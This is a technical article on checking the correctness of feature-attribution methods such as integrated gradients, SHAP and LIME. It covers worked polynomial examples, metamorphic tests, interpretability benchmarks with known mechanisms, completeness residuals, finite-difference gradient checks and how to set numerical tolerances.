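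For a baseline other than zero, the rule applies to differences from the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), let u = x₁ − 1 and v = x₂ − 1, so G becomes 4 + 7u − v + u² + 2uv + u²v. At (2, 3), where u = 1 and v = 2, integrated gradients gives (34/3, 2/3) and Shapley values give (11, 1). Both add up to 12, the change in G from 4 to 16. The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and a nonzero baseline can expose a program that multiplies by xᵢ instead, which a zero baseline cannot do because the two factors are then equal.

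### A test case that can't fail

The product x₁ · x₂ is easy to check mentally, but it is a poor first test because incorrect code can pass it. At (2, 3) the product equals 6, and because the exponents are equal, both methods give (3, 3). A program also returns (3, 3) if it swaps the two inputs, computes Shapley values under the name of integrated gradients, or divides the output by two regardless of the function. Each of these errors changes the answer on G.

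A computer algebra system can generate hundreds of better cases. It manipulates formulas exactly, without rounding to decimals. With the Python library SymPy, the calculation for G is short:

```python
from sympy import symbols, diff, integrate

x1, x2, t = symbols("x1 x2 t")
G = x1**2*x2 + 5*x1 - 2*x2
end, base = {x1: 2, x2: 3}, {x1: 0, x2: 0}

line = {v: base[v] + t*(end[v] - base[v]) for v in end}
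ig = [(end[v] - base[v]) * integrate(diff(G, v).subs(line), (t, 0, 1))
      for v in end]        # [18, -2]
```

A loop can then draw random exponents, coefficients, inputs and baselines. It should discard any case where two inputs get the same score, or where integrated gradients and Shapley values coincide, because those cases hide errors. The researcher should still work through a few cases by hand, because someone who wrote both the algebra script and the program under test may have misremembered the formula the same way in both.

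Numerical integration can also be exact for polynomials. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which averages a function over a few carefully placed points, integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly with m points. The gradients of G along the line have degree 2, so two points are enough. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this to trained models in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* by building a graph network entirely from polynomial operations. With four blocks, the degree along the line is at most 15, and eight points reduced the gap between the attributions' sum and the required total to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The polynomial network was less accurate than the standard one on four of the five datasets, by under a percentage point, and slightly more accurate on the fifth. Exact quadrature gives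 a second source of reference values, but it can't detect a fault in the gradients, because they still come from the model's own software.

Agreement on polynomials doesn't show how a method handles kinks, where the gradient doesn't exist. Most networks have kinks because they contain ReLU or maximum operations. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The two inputs are equal everywhere on the line from the baseline to (1, 1), so the gradient exists nowhere on it and integrated gradients has no value. A program will usually return numbers anyway. If it uses the common convention that the slope of ReLU at zero is 0, it returns (0, 1) when the maximum is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and (1, 0) when it is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Both answers add up to the correct total, even though the attribution is undefined.

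The comparison also needs a tolerance, because floating-point arithmetic can't represent 34/3 exactly. A test on G never runs the code that selects a layer, a token position or an output score in a language model, so a program can pass every polynomial case and still attribute the score of the wrong word.

### Checking one run against another

Nobody can derive the attributions of a large trained network by hand. A metamorphic test avoids the problem by checking a relation that should hold between two runs, even if the correct answer to each is unknown. For integrated gradients and for Shapley values that fill in missing inputs from a baseline, at least four relations are easy to test:

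| Change before the second run | Expected result | An error it detects | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an input that the function ignores | The new input gets 0 and the other scores stay the same | Sharing the total among all inputs | Swapping the scores of x₁ and x₂ |
| Exchange two inputs | Their scores change places | Computing Shapley values from only one order of switching | Sharing the total equally |
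| Add a constant to the output | All scores stay the same | Making the scores add up to the output, not to its change from the baseline | Any fault in code that uses only gradients |
| Rewrite the function in an equivalent form | All scores stay the same | A result that depends on how someone wrote a kink | A wrong formula that depends only on the function's values and gradients |

With only two inputs, the exchange test cannot detect a program that always reverses its list of scores. Such a program returns (−2, 18) for G and (18, −2) after the exchange, so the scores change places as they should. With three inputs and three different scores, four of the five possible reorderings would reveal the error.

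Correct code can also fail a test because of the method it implements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that the established methods DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different attributions for equivalent networks, so a correct implementation of either may fail the rewriting test. Similarly, Shapley values computed by inferring a missing feature from the others can fail the unused-input test, because they can give credit to an input that the model does not use, as in the earlier example of two features that are always equal.

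These four tests together are still weaker than a comparison with one exact answer. Gradient times input gives (34, 6) on G and passes all four, because an unused input has a gradient of zero, adding a constant doesn't change any gradient, exchanging inputs exchanges their gradients, and rewriting a smooth function leaves its gradients the same. If a program returned these numbers as integrated gradients, comparing them with the exact answer, (18, −2), would reveal the error.

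A fifth relation would also detect it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the axiom that converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius shouldn't change the attributions, as long as the baseline and the model change with it. Suppose a model returns the temperature in Celsius, the input is 20 and the baseline is 10. Integrated gradients gives 10. In Fahrenheit, the input is 68, the baseline is 50 and the gradient is 5/9, so integrated gradients still gives 10. Gradient times input gives 20 in Celsius and about 37.8 in Fahrenheit.

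A test can miss an error even when the relation it checks is true of the correct function. In the example of the misplaced bracket, the correct function has the same value at x and −x, so a metamorphic test could compare the program's outputs at 1 and −1. The faulty program passes because it returns 3 both times, although the correct value is −3. Before relying on a relation, it's worth writing down an error that would break it.

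### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Metamorphic tests can also compare explanations across models. A "Rashomon set" is a group of models that predict about equally well but may do so in different ways. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (June 2026) used such sets to test the popular explanation methods SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input.

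They trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, Californian house prices (8 features) and red wine ratings (11 features). They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 for housing, all variants of gradient boosting, and 27 for wine, from two tree-based families. On 50 test inputs, they shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared the change in the prediction with the explanation. The table shows how often each relation failed.

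| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-scoring feature moves the prediction more than the bottom-scoring one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
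| Features with scores near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations did rank features better than random scores. The rank correlation between a feature's score and its effect averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data. Random scores gave roughly zero. The sizes of the scores were much less reliable than their order.

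The failure rates aren't error rates for SHAP or LIME. Spieker and colleagues warn that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer failed, since low-ranking features can matter through interactions. Even without interactions, correct Shapley values can break the first and last relations, because they depend on how far each feature is from its average as well as on how sensitive the model is to it. For example, if the model is 3x₁ + x₂ and both features average zero and vary independently, the exact Shapley values at the input (0.5, 2) are (1.5, 2), so x₂ scores higher. But raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by 3, while raising x₂ by 1 changes it by only 1. Some of the violations in the table may be of this kind.

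For the third relation, when SHAP gave two models different top features, the difference rarely matched a real difference in sensitivity, and did so about as often as with random scores. Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of these disagreements come from the explainer rather than the models. However, only 10% to 12% of the comparisons involved such a disagreement. Under LIME, practically all 27 wine models had the same top feature on every input, so there was almost nothing to test. A version of the score that counted every pair of models still gave LIME a perfect 1.00, which could easily be mistaken for strong support. Spieker and colleagues avoided this by reporting how often each relation applied, and all reports of metamorphic tests should include this rate. They couldn't determine whether one wine feature really dominates or whether LIME hides differences between the models.

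The study used small tabular models. Its results depend on the size of the shift, which the researchers chose after preliminary experiments. Shifting one feature while holding the others fixed can also create unrealistic inputs.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Exact answers are possible for whole networks if the researcher decides in advance what the network computes, but designing only the data isn't enough. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images they had designed so that the labels depended on objects both in the centre and near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images while using only the objects near the edge. An attribution that ignored the centre would have been correct for this network but would have failed a comparison with the designed features.

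Zhang and colleagues set their networks' weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters and identifies the most common foreground colour in an image. One group of neurons outputs 1 only when a pixel's red, green and blue values all match a target colour, and later layers count the matches. By design, every foreground pixel matters equally and the background doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues compared each method's attributions with this known answer, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls if irrelevant pixels get credit or relevant pixels get too little. A method failed if it scored below 0.5.

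Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, an almost black grey. They failed because black does not represent absence in this network, not because of the formula. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but failed when Zhang and colleagues also scored the direction of each pixel's effect. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions.

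Zhang and colleagues also tested a common way to evaluate attributions without a known answer, which is to insert or delete pixels in order of their scores and watch the output. They made a version of the network that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do with unfamiliar inputs. They then checked how well each evaluation's ranking of attribution methods agreed with the true ranking. The rank correlation for insertion fell from 0.42 in the plain network to 0.02 in the unpredictable one, and for deletion it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

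In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that turns short programs into weights for transformers, the networks behind language models. The programmer knows which part of the network carries out each step because the compiler put it there. Most of the compiled weights are zero, and each feature has its own dimension, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into shared dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. One compressed network still sorted its input almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way. It had apparently started to store positions as a number instead of as separate categories, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

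In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to follow a known program. They assigned each step of the program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced that part's activation with its value on another input, and penalised the network unless its output changed as the program's would after the same replacement. Earlier researchers had introduced this procedure, but it didn't test the unassigned parts, which could also affect the output. *InterpBench* uses a stricter version that also replaces activations in those parts and penalises any change in the output.

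The resulting 86 small transformers have weights that look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, using circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. Attribution patching did poorly in the new comparison, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion, also using circuits worked out by hand.

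Gupta and colleagues conclude that attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC because they found no significant difference between the two. That conclusion needs an equivalence test, since 16 networks may be too few to reveal a difference.

Replacing activations outside the benchmark's "known" circuits with their averages has no effect on the output, but setting them to zero does. The training penalises an unassigned part only if its contribution varies between inputs, so a part can add the same non-zero amount every time without penalty. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Anyone using the benchmark should treat the circuits as correct for replacements between inputs, but not for every intervention.

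*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses strict training to put the same program into transformers with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 attention heads. It also uses several different learned programs for the same task. Tests of methods for recognising shared mechanisms can then include both matching and non-matching networks.

Other benchmarks test sparse autoencoders. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from known features and find that one type of autoencoder gets better at reconstructing the activations without learning the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap on the same benchmark. One autoencoder explained 89% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between the true features and their closest learned matches was only 0.49. Judged by reconstruction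 alone, it would have looked successful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the data to examine the evaluation scores themselves, with test cases that include a perfect autoencoder made from the true features and some deliberately damaged ones.

### Does failure on an artificial network matter?

People don't want to interpret constructed networks themselves, and a method could do badly on a hand-built colour counter and well on a real language model, or the reverse. The researchers who build these networks mostly agree. Zhang and colleagues say their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and Lindner and colleagues call compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" for a technique.

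To narrow the gap, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and a gate that lets only the eight most active through at a time, so its output is a sum of eight vectors that anyone can read from the weights. In the middle layer, transcoders recovered these vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders.

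The comparison favours transcoders, since a transcoder has almost the same form as this model's MLP, and the researchers gave it the correct width and number of active features. Transcoders don't match ordinary MLPs this closely. Even with these advantages, the transcoder reached only 0.71. Less is also known in advance about this model than about a compiled network. Korznikov and colleagues know which vectors the model adds together, but nobody specified an algorithm for it to follow, and they had to search for its circuits in the usual way.

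The usual reply to the objection is that a counterexample doesn't have to be typical. People often present attribution methods as suitable for any network of a certain kind. AttributionLab defines a method as faithful for a class of models only if it scores above the threshold on every model in the class, so one failure is enough to refute the claim. Passing on many models doesn't prove it, because the method could still fail on another.

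Gupta and colleagues go further and call their benchmark a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny network with one task won't give faithful results in a leading language model. I expect that to hold for many methods, but their results suggest that attribution patching may be an exception. It may have done badly because the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to agree perfectly with the programs. The failure still refutes the claim that attribution patching works on transformers in general. Its defenders can instead claim that it works on networks with ordinary gradients, but then they have to state that condition and test the claim on networks that meet it.

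## Numerical checks: totals, step counts and tolerances

The completeness check compares the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′), the total they should equal. It works on trained networks as well as small functions, and it needs only two extra runs of the model, one on the input and one on the baseline. It is therefore a sensible first check on any complete method.

### What the residual measures

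If the code for integrated gradients is correct, its residual comes entirely from numerical integration, apart from rounding. The proof is short. Let g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the model's output a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

with the gradients taken at that point. Each term in the sum is the quantity that integrated gradients averages along the line for input i, so the attributions add up to the average of g′. The exact average is g(1) − g(0), which equals F(x) − F(x′). A program averages g′ over a finite number of points instead, and the residual is the error in that average. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, use the same argument to show that attributions along any smooth path from baseline to input are complete.

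For F = x₁² · x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, g(t) = 12t³ and g′(t) = 36t², which averages 12. With 10 steps, the right-endpoint rule takes the slope at 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Because the slope rises along the line, its value at the end of each step is higher than its average over that step, and the total is 13.86, a residual of 1.86. The midpoint rule takes the slope at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 and gives a total of 11.97, a residual of −0.03, with the same number of gradient calculations.

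The residual for any number of steps m follows from the formula for the sum of the first m squares, m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/6. The right-endpoint total is

(1/m) · Σ 36(p/m)² = 6(m + 1)(2m + 1)/m² = 12 + 18/m + 6/m²

where p runs from 1 to m. The residual is therefore 18/m + 6/m². The same method gives −3/m² for the midpoint rule. To bring the residual below 0.01, the right-endpoint rule needs 1,801 steps and the midpoint rule needs 18. The right-endpoint rule is still in use, and Michiels and colleagues place their own points this way.

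A large residual doesn't invalidate every claim. With 10 steps, the right-endpoint rule gives (9.24, 4.62) instead of (8, 4). Both scores are 15.5% too high, but their order and ratio are correct. The result supports the claim that x₁ gets twice the credit of x₂, but not the claim that x₁ gets 9.24.

In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model. They built classifiers for multiple-choice medical questions that give each answer a lower and an upper probability. They then attributed the gap to the prompt's tokens using expected gradients, which averages over randomly drawn baselines and random points on the line between each baseline and the input. On four artificial prompts, taking more samples barely changed the order of the tokens (the median rank correlation was 0.995), but the median residual was 0.065, above their threshold of 0.01. With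 an all-zero baseline, the rank correlation was still 0.98, but the median residual was 0.64, which is large for a gap that can't exceed 1. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the attribution values are accurate.

### Testing how the residual shrinks

A small residual can come from integration error in correct code or from a small fault. A researcher can tell them apart by increasing the number of steps. Integration error shrinks at a predictable rate, but many faults make the total converge to the wrong number, so the residual stops shrinking.

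Suppose the model has a third input with a small effect, so it computes x₁² · x₂ + 0.05x₃ with x₃ = 1, and a coding error leaves x₃ out of the attributions. The correct total is now 12.05.

| Steps | Right-endpoint, correct code | Midpoint, correct code | Midpoint, x₃ left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.860 | −0.0300 | −0.0800 |
| 20 | 0.915 | −0.0075 | −0.0575 |
| 40 | 0.454 | −0.0019 | −0.0519 |
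| 80 | 0.226 | −0.0005 | −0.0505 |

With correct code, doubling the steps roughly halves the right-endpoint residual and divides the midpoint residual by four. The faulty program's residual levels off at −0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, the faulty program would pass at every step count in the table, and the correct right-endpoint program would fail at every one.

Integration error can hide a fault. With x₃ left out, the right-endpoint rule gives a residual of only 0.00005 at 360 steps, because the integration error of +0.05 cancels the −0.05 error from the omission. Doubling the steps to 720 changes the residual to −0.025, which exposes the fault.

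The test takes a few lines of Python. Here `F` and `grad` are the function and its gradient, and `x` and `base` are arrays:

```python
import numpy as np

def residual(m):
    t = (np.arange(m) + 0.5) / m                  # midpoints
    g = np.mean([grad(base + s * (x - base)) for s in t], axis=0)
    return ((x - base) * g).sum() - (F(x) - F(base))

r = [residual(m) for m in (10, 20, 40)]
assert abs(r[0] / r[1] - 4) < 0.2
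assert abs(r[1] / r[2] - 4) < 0.2
```

The correct program gives a ratio of 4 both times. The program that omits x₃ gives 1.4 and then 1.1.

The expected rate depends on the method and the function. Error from random sampling, as in expected gradients, falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Kinks in the function also disrupt the rate. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with a zero baseline, the midpoint rule has no error with 10 steps but a residual of −0.09 with 11, because one of the 11 points lands exactly on the kink. On a ReLU network, it is safer to check that the residual falls over a wide range of step counts, say from 50 to 5,000, than to require it to fall fourfold each time the step count doubles. In every case the residual stops falling when it reaches the level of rounding error, so the researcher needs to know roughly what that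 level is.

The ratio test isn't needed where Gauss–Legendre quadrature is exact, as it is on F and on the polynomial networks of Feng and colleagues. Any residual larger than rounding error then indicates a fault. On those networks, the program has to attribute the raw class score, because converting the scores to probabilities isn't a polynomial operation.

### Step counts in practice

No step count suits every model. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, reported that integrated gradients usually takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations. More recent work on language models has used more. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The convergence delta, another name for the residual,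 changed little beyond 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, so they used 500 steps for those models. It converged more slowly and less smoothly for Qwen, so they used 1,000.

Choosing the step count by experiment on each model is good practice. But a flat curve is reassuring only if it levels off near zero, since the faulty program's result in the table above also changes little after 40 steps.

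Achara and colleagues averaged one prompt's attributions over 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of the baselines and 2,048 for the other five. The mean residual was 0.004 and the largest was 0.025, within their limits of 0.01 and 0.05. Using 2,048 points for every baseline would have taken more than three times as many gradient calculations. They also checked each baseline's residual before averaging, because residuals of +0.3 for one baseline and −0.3 for another would cancel in the average.

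The check has to come before any step that discards signs. Wang and Atanasova take absolute values before adding up the scores for each word, and Achara and colleagues turn each token's contributions into a single positive magnitude. Both steps are reasonable for ranking words, but the resulting scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

### What the total can't show

Swapping the scores of two inputs leaves their total unchanged. The residual is then the same as for correct code at every step count, so the shrinkage test can't detect the error either.

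Integration errors can also cancel between inputs. For x₁³ − x₂³ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, the correct attributions are (8, −8). With 10 steps, the right-endpoint rule gives (9.24, −9.24). These scores add up to the correct total of zero, but each is 15.5% too large in magnitude. Comparing each score at 10 and 20 steps would reveal the error, because both scores would change. Achara and colleagues include this comparison in their procedure. Besides checking the residual, they require the full contribution vectors from different runs to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 and to differ by no more than 10% of their length.

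Attributions can also add up correctly to the wrong total. In one of Achara and colleagues' examples, adding a test result to a prompt lowered the gap between the two probabilities by 0.479. Their baseline was the prompt without the test result, which they had to stretch to the length of the full prompt. Stretching it changed the model's output, so the difference between the full prompt and the baseline became +0.003. The integrated gradients attributions summed to within 0.00001 of that difference, so the check passed, but the attributions explained a tiny increase instead of the large decrease the researchers had set out to explain. They detected the shift by running the model on the baseline before and after stretching it, which doesn't require any attributions.

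A totals check can also fail on correct attributions if it compares the scores with the wrong output. By default, the SHAP library explains an XGBoost classifier's log-odds, not its probability. A researcher who compares the sum of the scores with the predicted probability will therefore find a large discrepancy even though the code is right.

### A symmetric function with unequal scores

SHAP's explainer for decision trees provides a real example of misplaced credit. A data set has two binary features, x₁ and x₂. Of its 1,000 points, 400 are at (0, 0), 100 at (0, 1), 100 at (1, 0) and 400 at (1, 1). The value to predict is 50 · (x₁ + x₂), so the features are interchangeable. Two decision trees learn this function perfectly, but one splits on x₁ first and the other on x₂ first.

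At (1, 1) both trees predict 100, which is 50 above the average. The exact Shapley values are (25, 25) for both trees. The tree explainer, run without background data, gives (32.5, 17.5) for one tree and (17.5, 32.5) for the other. Both pairs add up to 50, so they pass the library's additivity check, which runs by default.

The numbers can be worked out by hand. For the tree that splits on x₁ first, the explainer needs the average prediction when it knows neither feature, one of them, or both:

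| Known features | How the explainer proceeds | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Averages over all the data | 50 |
| x₁ = 1 | Follows one branch, where 400 of the 500 points have x₂ = 1 | 90 |
| x₂ = 1 | Follows both branches with equal weight, reaching 50 and 100 | 75 |
| Both | Follows a single path | 100 |

Learning x₁ adds 40 if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 32.5. Learning x₂ adds 25 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 17.5. The averages differ because the explainer uses the correlation between the features to update its estimate of x₂ from x₁, but not its estimate of x₁ from x₂. If it used the correlation both ways, either feature alone would give 90. If it ignored the correlation, either would give 75. In both cases the result would be (25, 25).

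One defence is that the explainer correctly computes a different quantity. SHAP's documentation supports this by describing two modes. The "tree_path_dependent" mode follows the tree and uses the number of training examples on each path as the background distribution, while the "interventional" mode needs a background data set. The library defaults to the tree-path mode when the user supplies no background data.

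This is a fair defence of the code, but it doesn't support the conclusion readers would naturally draw from the scores, that one feature contributed nearly twice as much to the prediction as the other. The feature the tree splits on first gets the larger score, even though the order of the splits doesn't affect any prediction. Anyone reporting these values should name the mode and avoid comparing the two features.

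Comparing implementations wouldn't have revealed the asymmetry, since a separate, faster implementation of the algorithm returns the same uneven scores. The rewriting test from the previous section does detect it, because the two trees compute the same function.

On some trained networks, you can check every integrated gradients score, not just the total. Hesse and colleagues proved that if multiplying all the inputs by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, then integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by k. For F, k is 3, and (24, 12) divided by 3 is (8, 4). For a ReLU network without bias terms, k is 1, so a single gradient calculation gives a reference value for each input, and comparing the scores with these values would expose a swapped pair. Hesse and colleagues found that removing the bias terms from ordinary networks reduced accuracy surprisingly little.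 The test can't check whether you used enough steps, because the gradient in such a network is constant along the line from the baseline to the input, and even a single step has no integration error. It would also miss a fault in the gradients, because both sides of the comparison use them.

### Checking the gradients

A finite-difference check tests the gradients separately. The program moves one input by a small step h in each direction and computes

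(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

which should be close to the gradient that the software reports.

If the step h is too large, the check suffers from truncation error, because the function curves between the two points. For x³ the formula gives 3x² + h² instead of 3x², so the error is h², and for other smooth functions it is also roughly proportional to h². If h is too small, rounding error dominates, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and dividing by h magnifies the rounding in proportion to 1/h. For a function whose values and derivatives are all around 1, the two errors balance at a step of roughly 10⁻⁵ in double precision (64 bits per number) and 5 × 10⁻³ in single precision (32 bits). At best, the check is accurate to about ten digits in double precision and five in single.

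PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck* performs this comparison with a default step of 10⁻⁶. It allows an absolute difference of 10⁻⁵ plus a relative difference of 10⁻³, or about 0.012 on a gradient of 12. According to an older version of the documentation, these defaults are meant for double precision, and the check will probably fail at lower precision.

F shows why. It is quadratic in x₁, so the formula has no truncation error and should return exactly 12 at (2, 3). In single precision with the default step, it returns 11.44, far outside the tolerance. Near 2, single-precision numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the computer can't move x₁ by exactly 10⁻⁶. It moves x₁ by 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ but divides as though the step were 10⁻⁶. A step of 0.001 gives an answer within 0.001 of 12, and the default step works well in double precision.

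In the PyTorch forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a user found that a standard layer failed the check in single precision. The advice was to convert everything to double precision or raise the step to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴. The user replied that only 10⁻² worked. Double precision is the better option for a test, even if the model normally runs in lower precision.

The check also has to use the function that the attribution code differentiates. Code for attribution graphs deliberately treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants, so its gradients should differ from finite differences of the full model. A valid check holds those quantities fixed while changing the input. Even correct code can disagree with finite differences at a kink. For ReLU at zero, the central-difference formula gives a slope of one half, while most software reports 0.

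Testing each input separately is too slow for a model with thousands of input dimensions. A faster check is to move all the inputs at once in a random direction v and compare the finite difference with the dot product of the gradient and v. Repeating this for a few random directions will detect most faults, including two swapped gradients, but won't identify which input is responsible.

### Low precision and results that vary between runs

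Large models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which limits how small a residual can be. The bfloat16 format keeps only about two to three significant digits. Near 12, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a residual of 0.03 can't be confirmed or ruled out from a bfloat16 output, however many integration steps are used.

It can even make the error worse if the program adds up the gradients in 16 bits. If a program adds 1,000 ones in bfloat16, one at a time, the total stops growing at 256, because the next number the format can represent is 258 and 257 rounds back down. Accumulating the sum in at least single precision avoids this problem. Achara and colleagues ran their models in 16-bit formats but averaged across groups of baselines in single precision, and they used single precision throughout when they needed accurate integrals.

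The other common 16-bit format, FP16, is more precise than bfloat16 but can't represent numbers above 65,504. One of Achara and colleagues' attribution calculations on Llama-2-7B produced infinite or undefined values in FP16 and ordinary ones in bfloat16. In most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than comparison with an undefined value returns false, so an undefined residual will pass a test that fails only when the residual is greater than the tolerance. Writing the test to pass only when the residual is less than or equal to the tolerance fixes this.

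Results can also vary between identical runs because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads, and for some operations the order in which they finish changes from run to run. By default, gradcheck allows no variation between repeated gradient calculations, so such an operation fails even if its gradients are accurate. The researcher can switch to a deterministic version of the operation if one exists. Otherwise, running the calculation 20 or 30 times shows how much the results vary, and the tolerance has to allow for that variation.

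### Setting a tolerance

A useful tolerance is larger than the numerical error of correct code and smaller than the error caused by any fault the test needs to detect. An error budget estimates the lower limit by adding up the known sources of numerical error. For the example with x₃, the midpoint rule with 100 steps has an integration error of 0.0003. In single precision, numbers near 12 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so rounding should add no more than about 10⁻⁵. The total is still about 0.0003, so a tolerance of 0.001 is roughly three times the expected error. Leaving out x₃ changes the total attribution by 0.05, fifty times the tolerance, so the test would detect it. If the budget had come to 0.1, a tolerance wide enough to allow that error would have missed this fault, and the researcher would have needed more steps or higher precision.

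There is no formula for the integration error on a trained network, but we can estimate it by doubling the number of steps. For the right-endpoint rule, the change from m to 2m steps roughly equals the remaining error. On F, the total moves from 13.86 to 12.915, a change of 0.945, and the remaining error is 0.915. For the midpoint rule on a smooth function, the remaining error is about a third of the change. Doubling the steps works for individual scores as well as the total, so we can use it to set a tolerance even where no reference value exists.

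Tolerances can be absolute, such as 0.01, or relative, such as 1% of the total. A relative tolerance scales with the output, which helps when one model's scores are around 10 and another's are around 1,000. It is misleading when large scores cancel and leave a total near zero. For example, the function x₁³ − x₂³ equals 0.012 at (2.001, 2), and the exact attributions are 8.012 and −8. Rounding them to bfloat16 gives 8 and −8, which add up to 0. The relative error in the total is 100%, even though each score is correct to within 0.2%. Dividing the residual by the sum of the absolute scores, about 16, gives a more sensible error of less than 0.1%.

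An absolute tolerance is too loose when the total to explain is smaller than the tolerance. In Achara and colleagues' example with the stretched prompt, the total was 0.0026 and the threshold for the mean residual was 0.01, so a program that returned zero for every token would have passed. Their residual of 0.00001 was small even relative to that total, but meeting the threshold didn't show this. They describe their thresholds as operational choices for their own study, and the 0.01 doesn't carry over to a model whose output has a different scale. One safeguard is to run the check on an all-zero attribution too, and to leave out any example on which the all-zero attribution passes.

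Methods that use random sampling need a tolerance based on repeated runs. Software-testing researchers have studied the same problem in machine-learning libraries, where a typical test trains a small model and checks that its error is below some bound. Developers tend to choose these bounds by intuition. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) addresses bounds so tight that correct code sometimes fails. In one example, a statistics library's test required the distance between two distributions to stay below 0.1, and it failed in 17 of 500 runs on unchanged code.

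Dutta and colleagues fitted a curve to the upper tail of 100 runs and used it to estimate the distance that 99.9% of runs would stay below, which was 0.2. They used this estimate as the new bound rather than the largest distance they had seen, about 0.15, because a later run could exceed that. A million further runs were consistent with the estimate, and the library's developers adopted the new bound. Across 35 unreliable tests, Dutta and colleagues proposed 28 fixes, of which 19 changed the bound and 9 reran the test after a failure. In the other seven tests, the existing bound was already looser than the one they would have suggested.

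Dutta and colleagues advise against fixing the random seed, which would also have made the tests stable, because a test run with only one set of random numbers could miss a bug that appears with others. For attributions, it makes sense to fix the seed when comparing two implementations on the same samples, as Achara and colleagues do, and to vary it when measuring accuracy.

FLEX assumes that the code is correct. If the code has a fault, the repeated runs include its effects, and the new bound will allow for them. *FASER*, by Xia, Dutta and colleagues, addresses the opposite problem, bounds that are too loose. It estimates how often correct code would pass at each possible bound, and how often the test would catch small faults deliberately added to the code. It then chooses the bound that best balances the two, while keeping the pass rate for correct code above 99%. Of 87 tests, 23 had bounds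 that could be tighter, and tightening them raised the detection rate for planted faults by about 16 percentage points on average. In one test of an adversarial attack, which alters a model's inputs to change its output, the bound went from 0.5 to 0.29.

The detection figures are somewhat inflated because Xia and colleagues counted only faults that clearly changed the distribution of the test's result (13 of 62 in the attack example). Their approach still seems the better model for attribution tests, because a tolerance based only on the variation between runs is set without considering which faults would pass.

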